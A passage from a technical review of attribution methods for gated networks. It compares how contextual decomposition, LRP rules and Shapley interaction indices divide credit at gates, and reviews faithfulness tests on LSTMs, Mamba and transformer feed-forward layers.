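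| GCD, IN set | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 0 | 1 | 1 |

CD gives a score of zero to $x_1$, which affects only the gate. The missing 0.5 is the product of $x_1$'s share of the gate and $x_2$'s signal. CD assigns this product to the context in both the pass for $x_1$ and the pass for $x_2$. If the Shapley average covers all orderings of the terms, including the intercept, $x_2$'s score falls to 0.17.

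An input's CD score also differs from the effect of that input alone. On its own, $x_2$ produces an output of 0 because it can't open the gate. CD still gives it 0.5, because CD divides the activation the gate has when $x_1$ is present and assigns half of the result to $x_2$. CD splits interactions inside an activation but not at a product, so its score has no fixed relation to the whole-model Shapley value. One invented example can't show how much the two differ in trained LSTMs.

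The claim is even weaker for the attention model that Kersten and colleagues add, because at its softmax they apply the function to β alone and leave everything else in γ, without averaging over orders.

The argument that CD saves computation also depends on which game it is supposed to approximate. CD compares one phrase with the rest of the text, and computing the exact Shapley value of that two-player game takes only four ordinary runs of the network. Scoring each word of a 20-word review against its context takes 42 runs, because two of the four are the same for every word. An analyst who wants those values can compute them directly. CD is useful instead for following a phrase's contribution through the gates.

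### Reporting interactions separately

Another option is to leave the interaction undivided and report it as a score of its own. With more than two words, the interaction of words $i$ and $j$ depends on which other words are present. For a set $T$ of other words, it is

$$
\Delta_{ij}v(T) = v(T\cup\{i,j\}) - v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T\cup\{j\}) + v(T).
$$

The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens introduced in 1999, is a weighted average of this quantity over all $T$:

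$$
I_{ij} = \sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}v(T).
$$

The weights come from ordering the players at random, with $i$ and $j$ entering together as one player. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) places the index in a larger family of indices that differ only in their weights and also cover groups of three or more players.

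The Shapley–Taylor index, which Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal published in 2020, uses other weights. For pairs it is

$$
J_{ij} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} \binom{n-1}{|T|}^{-1}\Delta_{ij}v(T).
$$

Here the words enter separately, and $T$ contains those that enter before both $i$ and $j$. Each single word's score is its effect alone, $v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)$. The scores of all words and pairs then add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.

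For a product of three inputs that each equal 1, the Shapley interaction index gives each pair 0.5, for a total of 1.5, although the output is 1. The Shapley–Taylor index gives each pair one third and each single input zero. The effect needs all three inputs, so this index still has to divide an interaction, but among pairs instead of single inputs.

With two words, both indices equal the ordinary interaction. For "not good", Shapley–Taylor assigns +1.0 to "good", −0.2 to "not" and −1.6 to the pair, which is easier to interpret than a single +0.2 for "good". But a 20-word review has 190 pairs, too many to read one by one, so studies of interactions usually look for patterns across many texts.

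### Interactions in text and speech models

Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, apply a version of the Shapley–Taylor index to GPT-2, which predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and BERT, which predicts tokens hidden inside a text. This is the conference version of the 2024 study *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*. They cut sentences from Wikipedia at 20 tokens, estimate the values by sampling random orders, and compute

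$$
\mathrm{STII}_{A,B} = \frac{\lVert \phi(\emptyset) - \phi(A) - \phi(B) + \phi(A,B)\rVert_2}{\lVert \phi(\emptyset)\rVert_2},
$$

where the arguments of $\phi$ name the tokens they remove. The norm combines the interactions for all possible predictions into one number and discards their signs, so the index shows how strongly two tokens interact but not whether they reinforce or oppose each other.

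The index falls as the pair moves away from the token being predicted. Singhvi and colleagues infer that the models treat distant text as a bag of words. That conclusion is too strong because the index divides by the size of the whole output, so a distant pair with almost no influence has a low index even if its small effect comes entirely from interaction. Saphra and Lopez's interdependence measure for LSTMs avoids this problem by dividing by the pair's joint contribution. The 2025 study also applies softmax to the outputs, and converting to probabilities can itself create interactions.

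The result for idioms is more convincing. Singhvi and colleagues separate strong multiword expressions such as "close call", whose words change their meaning, from weak ones such as "near miss", whose words also often occur together but keep their meaning. In both models, pairs of tokens within either kind of expression interact more than the average pair at the same distance, and pairs within strong expressions interact most. Frequent co-occurrence alone would not explain the difference between the two kinds.

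The evidence on syntax is weak. With both distances held constant, the interaction in GPT-2 decreases as the words move apart in the syntax tree. The correlation lies between −0.05 and −0.09, so syntactic distance explains less than 1% of the variation in rank, although Singhvi and colleagues call the correlation strong. In BERT, the significant correlations have both signs. In the 2024 version, Singhvi and colleagues reported the opposite contrast. They found negative correlations in both models, with stronger ones in BERT, and concluded that BERT relied more on syntax. *Shapley Interactions for Complex Feature Attribution*, a workshop abstract from the same project, drew the same conclusion. The 2024 version cut sentences at 50 tokens instead of 20, which may explain part of the change. Because the contrast reversed between versions, it is not a secure finding about either type of model.

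For speech, Singhvi and colleagues used wav2vec 2.0 and 198 English recordings totalling about 20 minutes. Neighbouring stretches of audio interacted more at boundaries between a consonant and a vowel than at boundaries between two consonants. Consonants that resemble vowels, such as the "y" sound in "universe", generally interacted more with their surroundings than consonants such as "p", which briefly block the flow of air. Both patterns fit what phoneticians know about speech, since the consonants around a vowel change how it sounds. Singhvi and colleagues note that their results are correlations and that the models are far smaller than current commercial ones.

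### Faster estimates of interactions

Research since 2025 has made it practical to compute interactions for longer inputs, mostly by assuming that few of them matter. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) finds that the vast majority of interactions in large language models are close to zero, which supports this assumption. *SPEX* (2025) learns to approximate the model's output for all $2^n$ coalitions from a limited sample. In a question-answering example with 128 sentences, it identified the three sentences that contained the answer as the most important three-way interaction.

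ProxySHAP, the method of Thies and colleagues, runs the model on a sample of coalitions and trains decision trees to predict the output from the list of inputs present. A coalition reaches a given leaf only if it includes certain inputs and excludes certain others, so the trees' interactions have an exact formula. The method can then use the same sample to correct for the difference between the trees and the model.

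In tests on 54 data sets, including language and image tasks, ProxySHAP had lower errors than the best earlier estimators. In one illustration, it used 2,048 runs to explain a model that matches images with text. The correction works best with few inputs, and Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30. For a fixed number of runs, the bound on its variance grows linearly with the number of inputs for pairs and quadratically for groups of three.

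Some studies reduce the number of players so that they can still compute every coalition. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) does this for long open-ended questions by treating uninformative words as fixed background and merging related words into phrases. Each merger halves the number of coalitions but hides any interaction between the merged words, such as the −1.6 between "not" and "good".

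## Testing whether the attributions are right

CD, GCD, LRP and the Shapley value can give the same word different scores even when each method's scores add up to the same total, so choosing between them requires tests. Some tests need only the network and the method, while others also need a task where the correct attribution is known.

### Checks that work on any network

The easiest check is to add up the scores, including whatever the method assigns to intercepts, stabilisers or a remainder such as γ. The total should equal the quantity that the method divides, and a mismatch usually means a programming error. All four rules for gated products pass this check, so passing it is weak evidence that the attributions are right.

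An input that the network can't use should get a score of zero. A word whose vector is all zeros is a convenient test because it adds nothing to the sum inside any gate or candidate update. LRP passes because it divides relevance in proportion to the summands. GCD's IN set fails because of its intercept product. A factorisation that sets the sigmoid of an empty sum to 0 also fails. This check suits methods that use a zero vector as the reference. If absence means deleting the word, a nonzero score can be correct, because even a zero vector takes up a time step in which the forget gate acts on the memory.

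It is also worth repeating the calculation with a different intercept order and a different reference. Changing the intercept order alone greatly changed GCD's results for singular subjects. If a conclusion holds for only one choice of order or reference, the researcher needs to justify that choice.

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed randomising the network's weights as another check. If the scores don't change, they can't depend on what the network has learned.

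### Adding and subtracting two numbers

A method can pass all these checks and still credit the wrong word. In their 2019 comparison, Arras and colleagues therefore trained LSTMs on a task where they knew which inputs mattered and by how much. Each input is a pair of numbers. At two random positions, the first number is nonzero and the second is zero, and at all other positions this is reversed. The network has to add or subtract the two nonzero first numbers and ignore the second numbers. For the sequence (0, 0.7), (0.9, 0), (0, 0.6), (0.6, 0), the sum is 1.5 and the difference is 0.3. Older versions of the task attach a marker to each relevant number, which Arras and colleagues avoided because it is unclear how much relevance a marker should get.

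Each network had one memory cell, an output layer without an intercept, and 17 weights. Training used sequences of 4 to 10 steps, and the test set had 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 steps. The numbers to add could be positive or negative, with an absolute value between 0.5 and 1, while the numbers to subtract were all positive. For each task, Arras and colleagues kept 50 networks with a mean squared error below 0.0001 on validation data. About half of the training runs on addition and about a third of those on subtraction reached this level.

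A correct attribution gives each relevant number a score that rises and falls with its value, and gives the other steps a score of zero. On the addition task, gradient times input, occlusion, signal-take-all and CD came close to this. Their scores correlated above 99.9% with both numbers, and more than 99.6% of the relevance fell on the two relevant steps. The equal split reached correlations of only 29% and 51%, and the proportional and absolute-value splits did worse.

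On subtraction, the correlation with the second number should be −100%. The averages over the 50 networks are:

| Method | Correlation with first number (%) | Correlation with second number (%) | Relevance on the two numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3 |
| Gradient times input | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3 |
| Occlusion | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4 |
| CD | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4 |
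| Equal split | 7.7 | −28.9 | 42.3 |
| Absolute-value split | 1.2 | −23.0 | 15.1 |
| Proportional split | 3.1 | −8.4 | 15.0 |

The 15% in the last two rows is what a method would get by spreading relevance evenly over 13 or 14 steps.

Occlusion and CD pass on addition and fail on subtraction because only subtraction depends on order. To add, the network can accumulate whatever arrives in the first slot while its gates stay nearly constant. To subtract, it has to treat a number differently if another came before it, so an attribution method has to divide the effect of that interaction between the two numbers.

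Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion fails because the network was always trained on sequences with two relevant numbers and becomes unreliable when one is missing. That may explain the −69.0%, but it doesn't explain why three quarters of occlusion's relevance falls on steps with irrelevant numbers, since removing one of those leaves both relevant numbers in place. A likely cause is that the replacement, the pair (0, 0), never occurs in training either, so the network was never trained to treat it as a blank. If so, occlusion correctly measures how the network responds to the changed sequence, and the expected answer describes the task rather than the network's behaviour on unfamiliar input. Shapley values of the whole model use even more sequences with such gaps, so they could fail in the same way.

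Arras and colleagues suspect that saturated gates make CD's factorisation inaccurate. The factorised shares always add up to the gate's value, so saturation can only shift credit between the summands. CD's treatment of interactions may matter more than saturation. Part of the second number's effect probably comes from cross-terms that involve both numbers, and CD puts these in γ whichever number is in focus. GCD's IN set uses the same factorisation but keeps some of these cross-terms, so running it on the same networks would help separate the two explanations. CD's results also vary widely across the 50 networks. Its correlation with the first number has a standard deviation of 39 points, which suggests that the networks learned to subtract in different ways.

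Saturated gates would also explain why gradient times input passes despite its double counting. The gradient through a saturated gate is near zero, so gradient times input gives almost all the credit to the signal, as signal-take-all does.

Arras and colleagues consider the test necessary but not sufficient, and its design favours signal-take-all. In their 2019 chapter, they report that this rule does worse on the arithmetic tasks when the LSTM has more memory cells. They suggest that such networks may also store a number's value in a gate, to which signal-take-all assigns no relevance. The same can happen on addition if all the numbers are positive. Including negative numbers helps to prevent this, since a gate can't be negative.

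### Deleting words from film reviews

For a test on real text, Arras and colleagues used an LSTM that sorts SST reviews into five classes from very negative to very positive. They took the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words and scored how much each word counted for or against the sentence's true class. They then deleted up to three words from each sentence. In sentences the LSTM had classified correctly, they deleted the most relevant words first and measured how far accuracy fell. In sentences it had misclassified, they deleted the least relevant words first and measured how far accuracy rose.

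The results are scaled so that 0 is the effect of deleting random words and 100 is the effect of deleting words according to occlusion scores based on the class probability.

| Method | Most relevant words first | Least relevant words first |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, probability | 100 | 100 |
| Occlusion, score before softmax | 96 | 50 |
| Signal-take-all | 97 | 49 |
| CD | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
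| Proportional split | 15 | 11 |
| Absolute-value split | −1 | −1 |
| Equal split | −3 | 3 |

In the 2019 chapter, Arras and colleagues deleted up to five words and got the same pattern. CD did well partly because its released code was corrected to exclude the end index of the phrase's range, which improved its results in every experiment of the 2019 comparison. Tests like these can therefore also expose programming errors.

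One of the test's weaknesses is that it measures nearly the same thing as occlusion, the effect of removing a word, so occlusion sets the top of the scale. The scale therefore shows how well the other methods predict the effects of deletion. That matters to someone editing a text, but a word can be important in other ways. Signal-take-all and CD predict the effects of deletion well without being designed to, which is evidence in their favour.

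The deletion test also uses only the ranking of the words. In the invented "not good" example, "not" has a lower score than "good" under all three rules for the interaction, so an analyst who starts with the least relevant word deletes "not" each time. The test can't distinguish the rules here, although they differ on whether "good" counts for or against the review.

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, object that deletion produces ungrammatical text, to which a network may respond oddly. Arras and colleagues acknowledge the broken syntax in their chapter. Replacing the words with zero vectors gave similar results, but text with zeros in place of words isn't normal either. The LSTM also classified only 46.3% of full sentences correctly in the five-class task, so many of its responses to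 deletion were on sentences it had already misclassified.

### Why the equal split loses the memory

The forget gate offers a more specific explanation for the equal split's near-random results than a problem with the Shapley value. The results seem to count against the Shapley value because the equal split is the exact Shapley answer for a product when gate and signal both have a reference of zero.

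Suppose the forget gate is fully open, with a value of 1, and nothing new enters the cell, so the cell's value stays the same. At each step backward, the equal split gives half of the cell's relevance to the forget gate. After ten steps, the cell has less than 0.1% of its relevance left, apart from any that returns through the hidden state. The rest has gone to the gates at the steps in between, and from there to their intercepts and to inputs that may be irrelevant. With the proportional and absolute-value splits, the cell loses relevance even faster when its value is small. If the gate is 1 and the cell's value is 0.5, the cell keeps only a third of its relevance at each step. This fits the addition results, where the equal split did worse on the first number, which has to be stored for more steps, than on the second.

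A reference of zero means that each gate gets credit for not being shut. With a more realistic reference, the Shapley value gives a different answer. Suppose the gate's value is 0.95, its resting value without any input is 0.90, and the signal's reference is still zero. The gate's fraction of the relevance is then

$$
\tfrac12\left(1 - \frac{0.90}{0.95}\right) = 0.026,
$$

and after ten such steps the memory still has 77% of its relevance. This is much closer to signal-take-all than to the equal split. The poor results therefore count against zero as the reference for a forget gate, not against Shapley values in general. Neither study by Arras and colleagues tested a Shapley split with a nonzero gate reference.

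A second possible cause is LRP's rule for sums, which can produce huge shares of opposite sign once relevance enters a gate. The tests don't show how much of the failure comes from this rule and how much from the split itself.

The moneybag game in the 2019 chapter supports the explanation based on the forget gate. The equal and proportional splits found both the moneybag and the actions that led to it, whereas signal-take-all missed them. The network had no forget gate to take relevance from the memory at each step. The evidence is limited, though, because it consists of two example sequences and a little of the relevance stayed in the input gate of the first step.

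### Pointing to the right sentence or the subject

Poerner and colleagues devised two tests that don't require deleting words. In the first, they shuffled sentences from many documents, joined them in groups of ten, and had a network classify each hybrid document. The original documents were Yelp reviews, which are positive or negative, and posts from 20 internet newsgroups. An attribution method scores a hit if the word it rates most relevant to the predicted class lies in a sentence from a document of that class. The second test uses subject-verb agreement. When a network correctly predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural, the most relevant word should be the subject.

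They tested five kinds of network. The table shows the percentage of hits for the LSTMs. LIMSSE, their own method, fits a linear model to the network's outputs on 3,000 random excerpts of one to six words.

| Method | Yelp | Newsgroups | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE | 93 | 83 | 67 |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 91 | 79 | 86 |
| DeepLIFT, signal-take-all | 94 | 78 | 85 |
| Cell decomposition | 92 | 77 | 86 |
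| Integrated gradients | 85 | 60 | 78 |
| Gradient times input | 81 | 59 | 73 |
| Occlusion, one word | 74 | 60 | 86 |
| Occlusion, seven words | 93 | 74 | 63 |
| Random word | 70 | 22 | 27 |

Yelp is an easy test, since picking a random word already scores 70%. The newsgroups separate the methods better. Occlusion's results depend on how many words it covers at a time. Covering one word has little effect when other words in a hybrid document support the same class, so a window of seven words does better there, but it is too imprecise for finding a single subject. LIMSSE does well on documents but finds the subject only 67% of the time, because its excerpts are too short to connect a verb with a distant subject. Always choosing the last word before the verb scores about the same (66%).

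LRP, DeepLIFT and cell decomposition all treat the gates as fixed weights, and they do well on all three tests. The results therefore show that these methods can find words that supply content, such as a topic word or a plural noun, but not whether a method can credit a word like "not", which may act mainly by changing a gate. Poerner and colleagues don't recommend cell decomposition despite its good results on LSTMs, because it ignores some routes by which information travels and was less consistent on the other networks.

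Both tests assume that the network uses the evidence a person would expect. Poerner and colleagues point out exceptions, such as a negative sentence in a positive review, or "few" as a sign that a plural verb is coming. Human judgements can be even further from what the network does. The surname "Kolstad" appears 13 times in the newsgroup collection, 11 of them in posts about electronics, so a network may well use it to recognise that topic. LRP marked the name as relevant, but the human annotator didn't. When Arras and colleagues put a negation before a strongly negative word, their sentiment LSTM still classified 99% of the pairs as negative or very negative. A heat map that showed the negation reversing the word would have looked sensible but misrepresented what the network did.

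Hao (2020), in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, reversed the agreement test by assuming that LRP with signal-take-all is reliable and using it to find out whether a language model relies on the subject. The model was trained by Gulordava and colleagues, and Jumelet and colleagues had studied it with GCD. Hao divided the difference in score between the two verb forms among the words and counted how often the subject had the largest share in absolute value. Across ten sentence templates, this percentage correlated with the model's accuracy at 0.65. He concludes that the model succeeds largely because it identifies the subject.

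The percentages are low. In simple sentences such as "The senators laugh", the model always chose the right verb, but the subject had the largest share of the credit in only 65% of cases. The only other word before the verb is "The", so it must have had the largest share in the other 35%, even though it is the same for singular and plural nouns. Either the model uses "The" in some way that isn't obvious, or LRP gives it too much credit. Hao concludes that the model uses the determiner to adjust the noun's contribution, but his experiment can't rule out an error in LRP.

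A low percentage can also have a good reason. In "The farmers smile and swim", the model can use "smile" to predict that the next verb is plural. The model was 99% accurate on sentences of this type, but the subject had the largest share in only 25% of cases.

### Networks that follow known rules

Setting a network's weights by hand removes the uncertainty about how it works. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, built four such LSTMs for three tasks with artificial strings. The tasks are to decide whether a string has more a's than b's; to recognise any of the subsequences ab, bc, cd and dc, even with other letters in between; and to predict the next closing bracket. Some of the networks keep counters in their cells, with the gates wide open, and others imitate an automaton. In the automaton for subsequences, the forget gate clears the cell at every step,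 and the hidden state carries the necessary information forward.

Hao tested five attribution methods (occlusion, the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and LRP with signal-take-all) on networks that all solve their tasks perfectly, and each method produced wrong heat maps. In the string aacb, both a's and the b are relevant because each a forms ab with the b, and the c is irrelevant. Some heat maps highlighted the c and others missed an a. LRP sometimes assigned no relevance to any symbol because intermediate values had been rounded to zero.

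The gradient-based methods gave clearly different heat maps for the counter network and the automaton network, although both recognise the same subsequences. This doesn't strictly violate implementation invariance, because the two networks can differ on vectors that don't represent any letter. But someone who cares only about the classification would get two explanations for the same behaviour.

Some of the failures depend on what one expects of an attribution. Hao expects every symbol that belongs to one of the subsequences to get a nonzero score. Consider an ideal recogniser that skips missing symbols and outputs 1 if it finds a subsequence and 0 otherwise. For the input *aacb*, occlusion gives each *a* a score of zero, because the other *a* still forms *ab* with the *b*. These scores correctly measure the effect of removing one letter, but they fail Hao's criterion. The Shapley value gives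 ⅔ to the *b*, ⅙ to each *a* and nothing to the *c*, which meets the criterion. Hand-built LSTMs may not skip missing symbols as reliably, and Hao didn't test Shapley values, CD or the other product rules.

In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) applied a similar idea to interactions. They trained small LSTMs to tell well-formed strings from slightly corrupted ones and used only networks with perfect accuracy on both training and test data. Such a network must have learned the rule, even though its weights were not set by hand. They then checked whether the symbols linked by the rule also had the strongest interactions. Their measure is 1 if the correct partner always ranks first and about 0.5 if the ranking is random.

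In the simplest language, the first two symbols must be identical and the rest are random. The Shapley interaction index scored 0.70 with a zero vector as the reference and a perfect 1.00 with references drawn from well-formed strings. Integrated Hessians, which applies integrated gradients twice, scored 1.00 with well-formed strings and 0.31 with corrupted ones.

The other main language has nested round and square brackets, where each opening bracket should interact most with the one that closes it. Jumelet and Zuidema also did a case study in natural language. They further trained RoBERTa, a language model, to judge whether English sentences are acceptable, then checked whether each word interacts most with the word it depends on in the sentence's syntax tree. In the table, "joint removal" is the drop in output when both symbols are missing. It is not strictly an interaction, because it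 includes the effects of each symbol alone.

| Measure | Brackets, zero vector | Brackets, other type | Brackets, sampled | English, zero vector | English, padding token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Joint removal | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

The "other type" reference, which swaps round and square brackets, suits this language well. If the output is 1 for a well-formed string and 0 otherwise, changing one bracket in a well-formed string makes the output 0, but changing both brackets of a matching pair leaves it at 1. With the rest of the string in place, the interaction of a matching pair is therefore $1 - 0 - 0 + 1 = 2$, while for any other two brackets it is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$. The "sampled" reference does almost as well and isn't specific to brackets.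 It draws the missing symbols from strings that agree with the symbols still present.

English words have no counterpart to the other type of bracket, and Jumelet and Zuidema left sampled references of this kind for later research. The zero vector did little better than chance on brackets for the two Shapley indices, but it gave some of the best results on English. Success on a small artificial task may not carry over to a large language model, a difficulty Jumelet and Zuidema call the attribution generalisation problem. Another possible explanation, they say, is that RoBERTa relies less on syntactic dependencies than they expected. The English scores measure agreement with a parser, so a method that described RoBERTa accurately could still score low.

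## Applying the rules to state-space models and transformers

Transformers have largely replaced LSTMs in language processing, and newer recurrent networks now compete with transformers. All these networks still multiply signals by gates, so an attribution method needs a rule for dividing the credit for each product between the signal and the gate.

### Where the products occur now

Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced in 2023, is a selective state-space model. Like an LSTM, it reads a sequence step by step and carries a state $h_t$ forward:

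$$
h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t .
$$

The network computes $\bar A_t$, $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$ from its input, so they act roughly like an LSTM's forget, input and output gates. Each Mamba block then multiplies $y_t$ by another gate, which applies SiLU, $x\,\sigma(x)$, to a weighted sum of the block's input.

A transformer processes all the tokens in parallel. Its attention layers compute a vector called a value for each token, multiply it by an attention weight and add up the results. The weights come from a softmax over dot products between the query vector of the position being updated and the key vectors of the tokens it attends to. Feed-forward layers sit between the attention layers, and in many recent models, including Llama and Qwen2, they have their own gates. The SwiGLU version computes $\mathrm{SiLU}(W_1x)\odot W_2x$, where both factors depend on the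 same vector $x$.

In 2024, Beck and colleagues introduced the xLSTM, a version of the LSTM whose input gate uses an exponential function instead of a sigmoid and can therefore exceed 1.

| Product | Gate | Signal | Gate's value if its summands are all zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM cell | sigmoid | old memory or candidate update | 0.5 |
| Mamba's output gate | SiLU | output of the state-space model | 0 |
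| SwiGLU layer | SiLU | weighted sum | 0 |
| Attention over $n$ tokens | softmax weight | value vector | $1/n$ |
| xLSTM input gate | exponential | candidate update | 1 |

The last column is relevant to the equal split, which assumes that an absent gate has a value of zero. This assumption is natural for SiLU but odd for a sigmoid.

### How MambaLRP removes the doubled relevance

Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, adapted layer-wise relevance propagation to Mamba. They started with gradient times input and checked whether the relevance entering each component equals the relevance leaving it. Where it didn't, they changed the gradient calculation without changing the network's output. Apart from normalisation layers, for which a rule already existed, they found three places where relevance was not conserved.

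For the SiLU function, $y = x\,\sigma(x)$, gradient times input gives $x$ the relevance of $y$ plus an extra term containing $\sigma'(x)\,x^2$. At $x = 2$, the output is 1.76 but $x$ gets 2.18. MambaLRP removes the extra term by treating $\sigma(x)$ as a constant during the backward pass. This is uncontroversial because both factors come from the same $x$, so all the relevance has to end up there.

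In the recurrence, $\bar A_t$, $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the input, so ordinary gradients assign credit through them as well as through $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$. MambaLRP treats all three as constants. This is the signal-take-all rule, and as in an LSTM, it gives no credit to words that act only through a gate.

The third is the gate on the block's output. Write $z_A$ for the output of the state-space model, $z_B$ for the gate and $y = z_Az_B$ for their product. After the first two changes, each factor is linear in the block's input, apart from intercepts. The product is then quadratic, and gradient times input returns exactly twice the relevance of $y$. MambaLRP replaces the product by

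$$
y = \tfrac12\, z_Az_B + \tfrac12\,[z_Az_B]_{\text{constant}} .
$$

The value of $y$ stays the same, but gradients flow through only half of it. This small change to the forward pass implements the equal split.

The input of a Mamba block is also added directly to the block's output, so some routes from a word to the model's output pass through many gates and others through few. The correction can therefore change the ranking of the scores, whereas it would only rescale them if every route passed through the same number of gates. Ordinary gradients count a route through ten gates 1,024 times as heavily as the corrected version does.

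Freezing one factor would also restore conservation. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues prefer the equal split because it "better maintains the directionality given by the gradient". The gradient of the product has one term for each factor. Halving both terms preserves their proportion, whereas freezing a factor deletes one. They ruled out freezing $z_A$ without testing it, because it carries the information from earlier tokens.

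### What the faithfulness tests found

The comparison of methods removed the parts of each input step by step, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant. With a good method, the score of the predicted class falls quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. The area between the two score curves measures this difference and is about zero for a random ranking. The table shows the results for three sizes of Mamba that classify short biographies by medical occupation, and for a vision version that classifies photographs from ImageNet.

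| Method | 130M | 1.4B | 2.8B | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaLRP | 3.91 | 4.23 | 7.08 | 4.72 |
| MambaAttr, based on attention | 3.13 | 3.01 | 5.33 | 2.68 |
| LRP with a rule for normalisation only | 2.22 | 3.46 | 5.31 | 2.55 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.94 | 1.22 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.63 | −1.43 | −0.02 |

MambaLRP also had the highest score on the three other text collections. It needs one forward and one backward pass and took about 0.03 seconds per biography, compared with almost a second for integrated gradients. A large part of its gain over gradient times input comes from an LRP rule unrelated to gates, which treats the standard deviation in the normalisation layers as a constant.

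Further experiments changed one rule at a time:

| Version | Film reviews (SST-2) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Full MambaLRP | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Without the SiLU rule | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Output gate with doubled relevance | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Output gate frozen | 1.577 | 3.592 |
| Recurrence with ordinary gradients | 0.577 | 0.144 |

Freezing the output gate conserves relevance but does worse than leaving the doubling in place. So conservation can't explain why the equal split does better here. Keeping both terms of the gradient seems to matter more, as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggested.

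The rules also depend on one another. On ImageNet, the version that lacks only the recurrence rule scores 0.144, lower than the 2.548 for LRP with only the normalisation rule, which has none of the three. Adopting the rules one at a time could therefore make the explanations worse before they improve.

### Why the equal split failed on LSTMs

On an LSTM trained on film reviews, the equal split predicted the effects of deleting words no better than chance, while signal-take-all did almost as well as occlusion. For Mamba's output gate, the equal split does better than signal-take-all. The type of test is unlikely to explain this reversal, since both studies deleted words from reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. However, the LSTM study removed at most three words and measured accuracy, while the Mamba study removed all the words in steps and measured the class score.

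A better explanation is where the split takes place. In the LSTM, Arras and colleagues applied it at every gate, including the forget gate, so the memory lost half its relevance at each time step. MambaLRP freezes the gates inside the recurrence and halves relevance only at the block's output. Relevance is therefore split once per block, regardless of the text's length. The recurrence rule was important in the experiments, which fits this explanation, but they compare freezing only with ordinary gradients, not with an equal split.

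The shape of the gate probably matters too. With a signal of 0.64, summands of 1 and −0.99 get scores of about 16 and −16 in a half-open sigmoid gate, but only 0.16 and −0.16 in a SiLU gate, whose value is 0.005. Cancelling summands can't produce huge scores in a SiLU gate, because its value approaches zero as their sum does.

Two experiments, which neither study included, would help distinguish between these explanations. One would freeze an LSTM's forget and input gates and split the product only at the output gate. The other would apply the equal split to $\bar A_t$ in Mamba.

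The choice of rule affects conclusions about a network's memory. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used MambaLRP on 127 texts of up to 8,192 tokens and found that the smallest Mamba model relied mostly on the last few tokens, but also on tokens throughout the text. Halving the relevance at every step would have hidden any such long-range evidence. In another test, a larger model had to find a passkey, 6300, in a long text of filler sentences. It gave the right number, which an accuracy score would have counted as a success, but MambaLRP traced the answer to a misleading sentence about a room 6300.

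### Gated feed-forward layers

In a Mamba block, the split between the two factors determines how much credit can reach earlier tokens, because $z_A$ depends on the past and $z_B$ mainly on the current position. In a SwiGLU layer, both factors come from the same position, so any rule that conserves relevance gives that position the same total, apart from intercepts. The rule affects only how that total is divided among the components of the position's vector. This division can still change the scores of other tokens lower in the network, because attention layers draw those components from different positions.

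Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, used the equal split in these layers to find which parts of a language model produce a behaviour. The standard technique, activation patching, runs the model on one prompt, replaces one component's output with its output on another prompt, and measures how the result changes. Doing this for every component takes many runs. Attribution patching estimates the change by multiplying the difference in the component's output by a gradient, and relevance patching (RelP) replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP.

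They tested both estimates on 100 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair is a sentence such as "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to", which the model should complete with [A], and the other swaps the two names. The table gives the correlation with activation patching for the outputs of the feed-forward layers.

| Model | Gated layers | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
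| GPT-2 Small | no | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Large | no | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Pythia-410M | no | 0.501 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | yes | 0.717 | 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B | yes | 0.471 | 0.622 |
| Gemma2-2B | yes | 0.910 | 0.952 |

RelP is clearly the better estimate, but the table gives little evidence about the product rule. The largest gains are in GPT-2, which has no gated layers, so those gains must come from the rules for normalisation and activation functions. The study didn't test Qwen2 or Gemma 2 with those rules but without the equal split.

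There is also a reason to doubt that the equal split is always right for this purpose. Suppose a component feeds both factors of a product, so that the output is $x^2$, and $x$ is 1 on the original prompt. The estimates depend on how far patching moves $x$:

| Patched value of $x$ | True change | Ordinary gradient | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.19 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | −0.75 | −1 | −0.5 |
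| 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

The equal split is exact if patching removes the component's contribution entirely. If patching changes the contribution only slightly, the ordinary gradient is nearly right and the equal split is off by half. Patching between two prompts that differ only in the order of two names may produce either kind of change. If the error were the same for every component, it would not affect the correlation.

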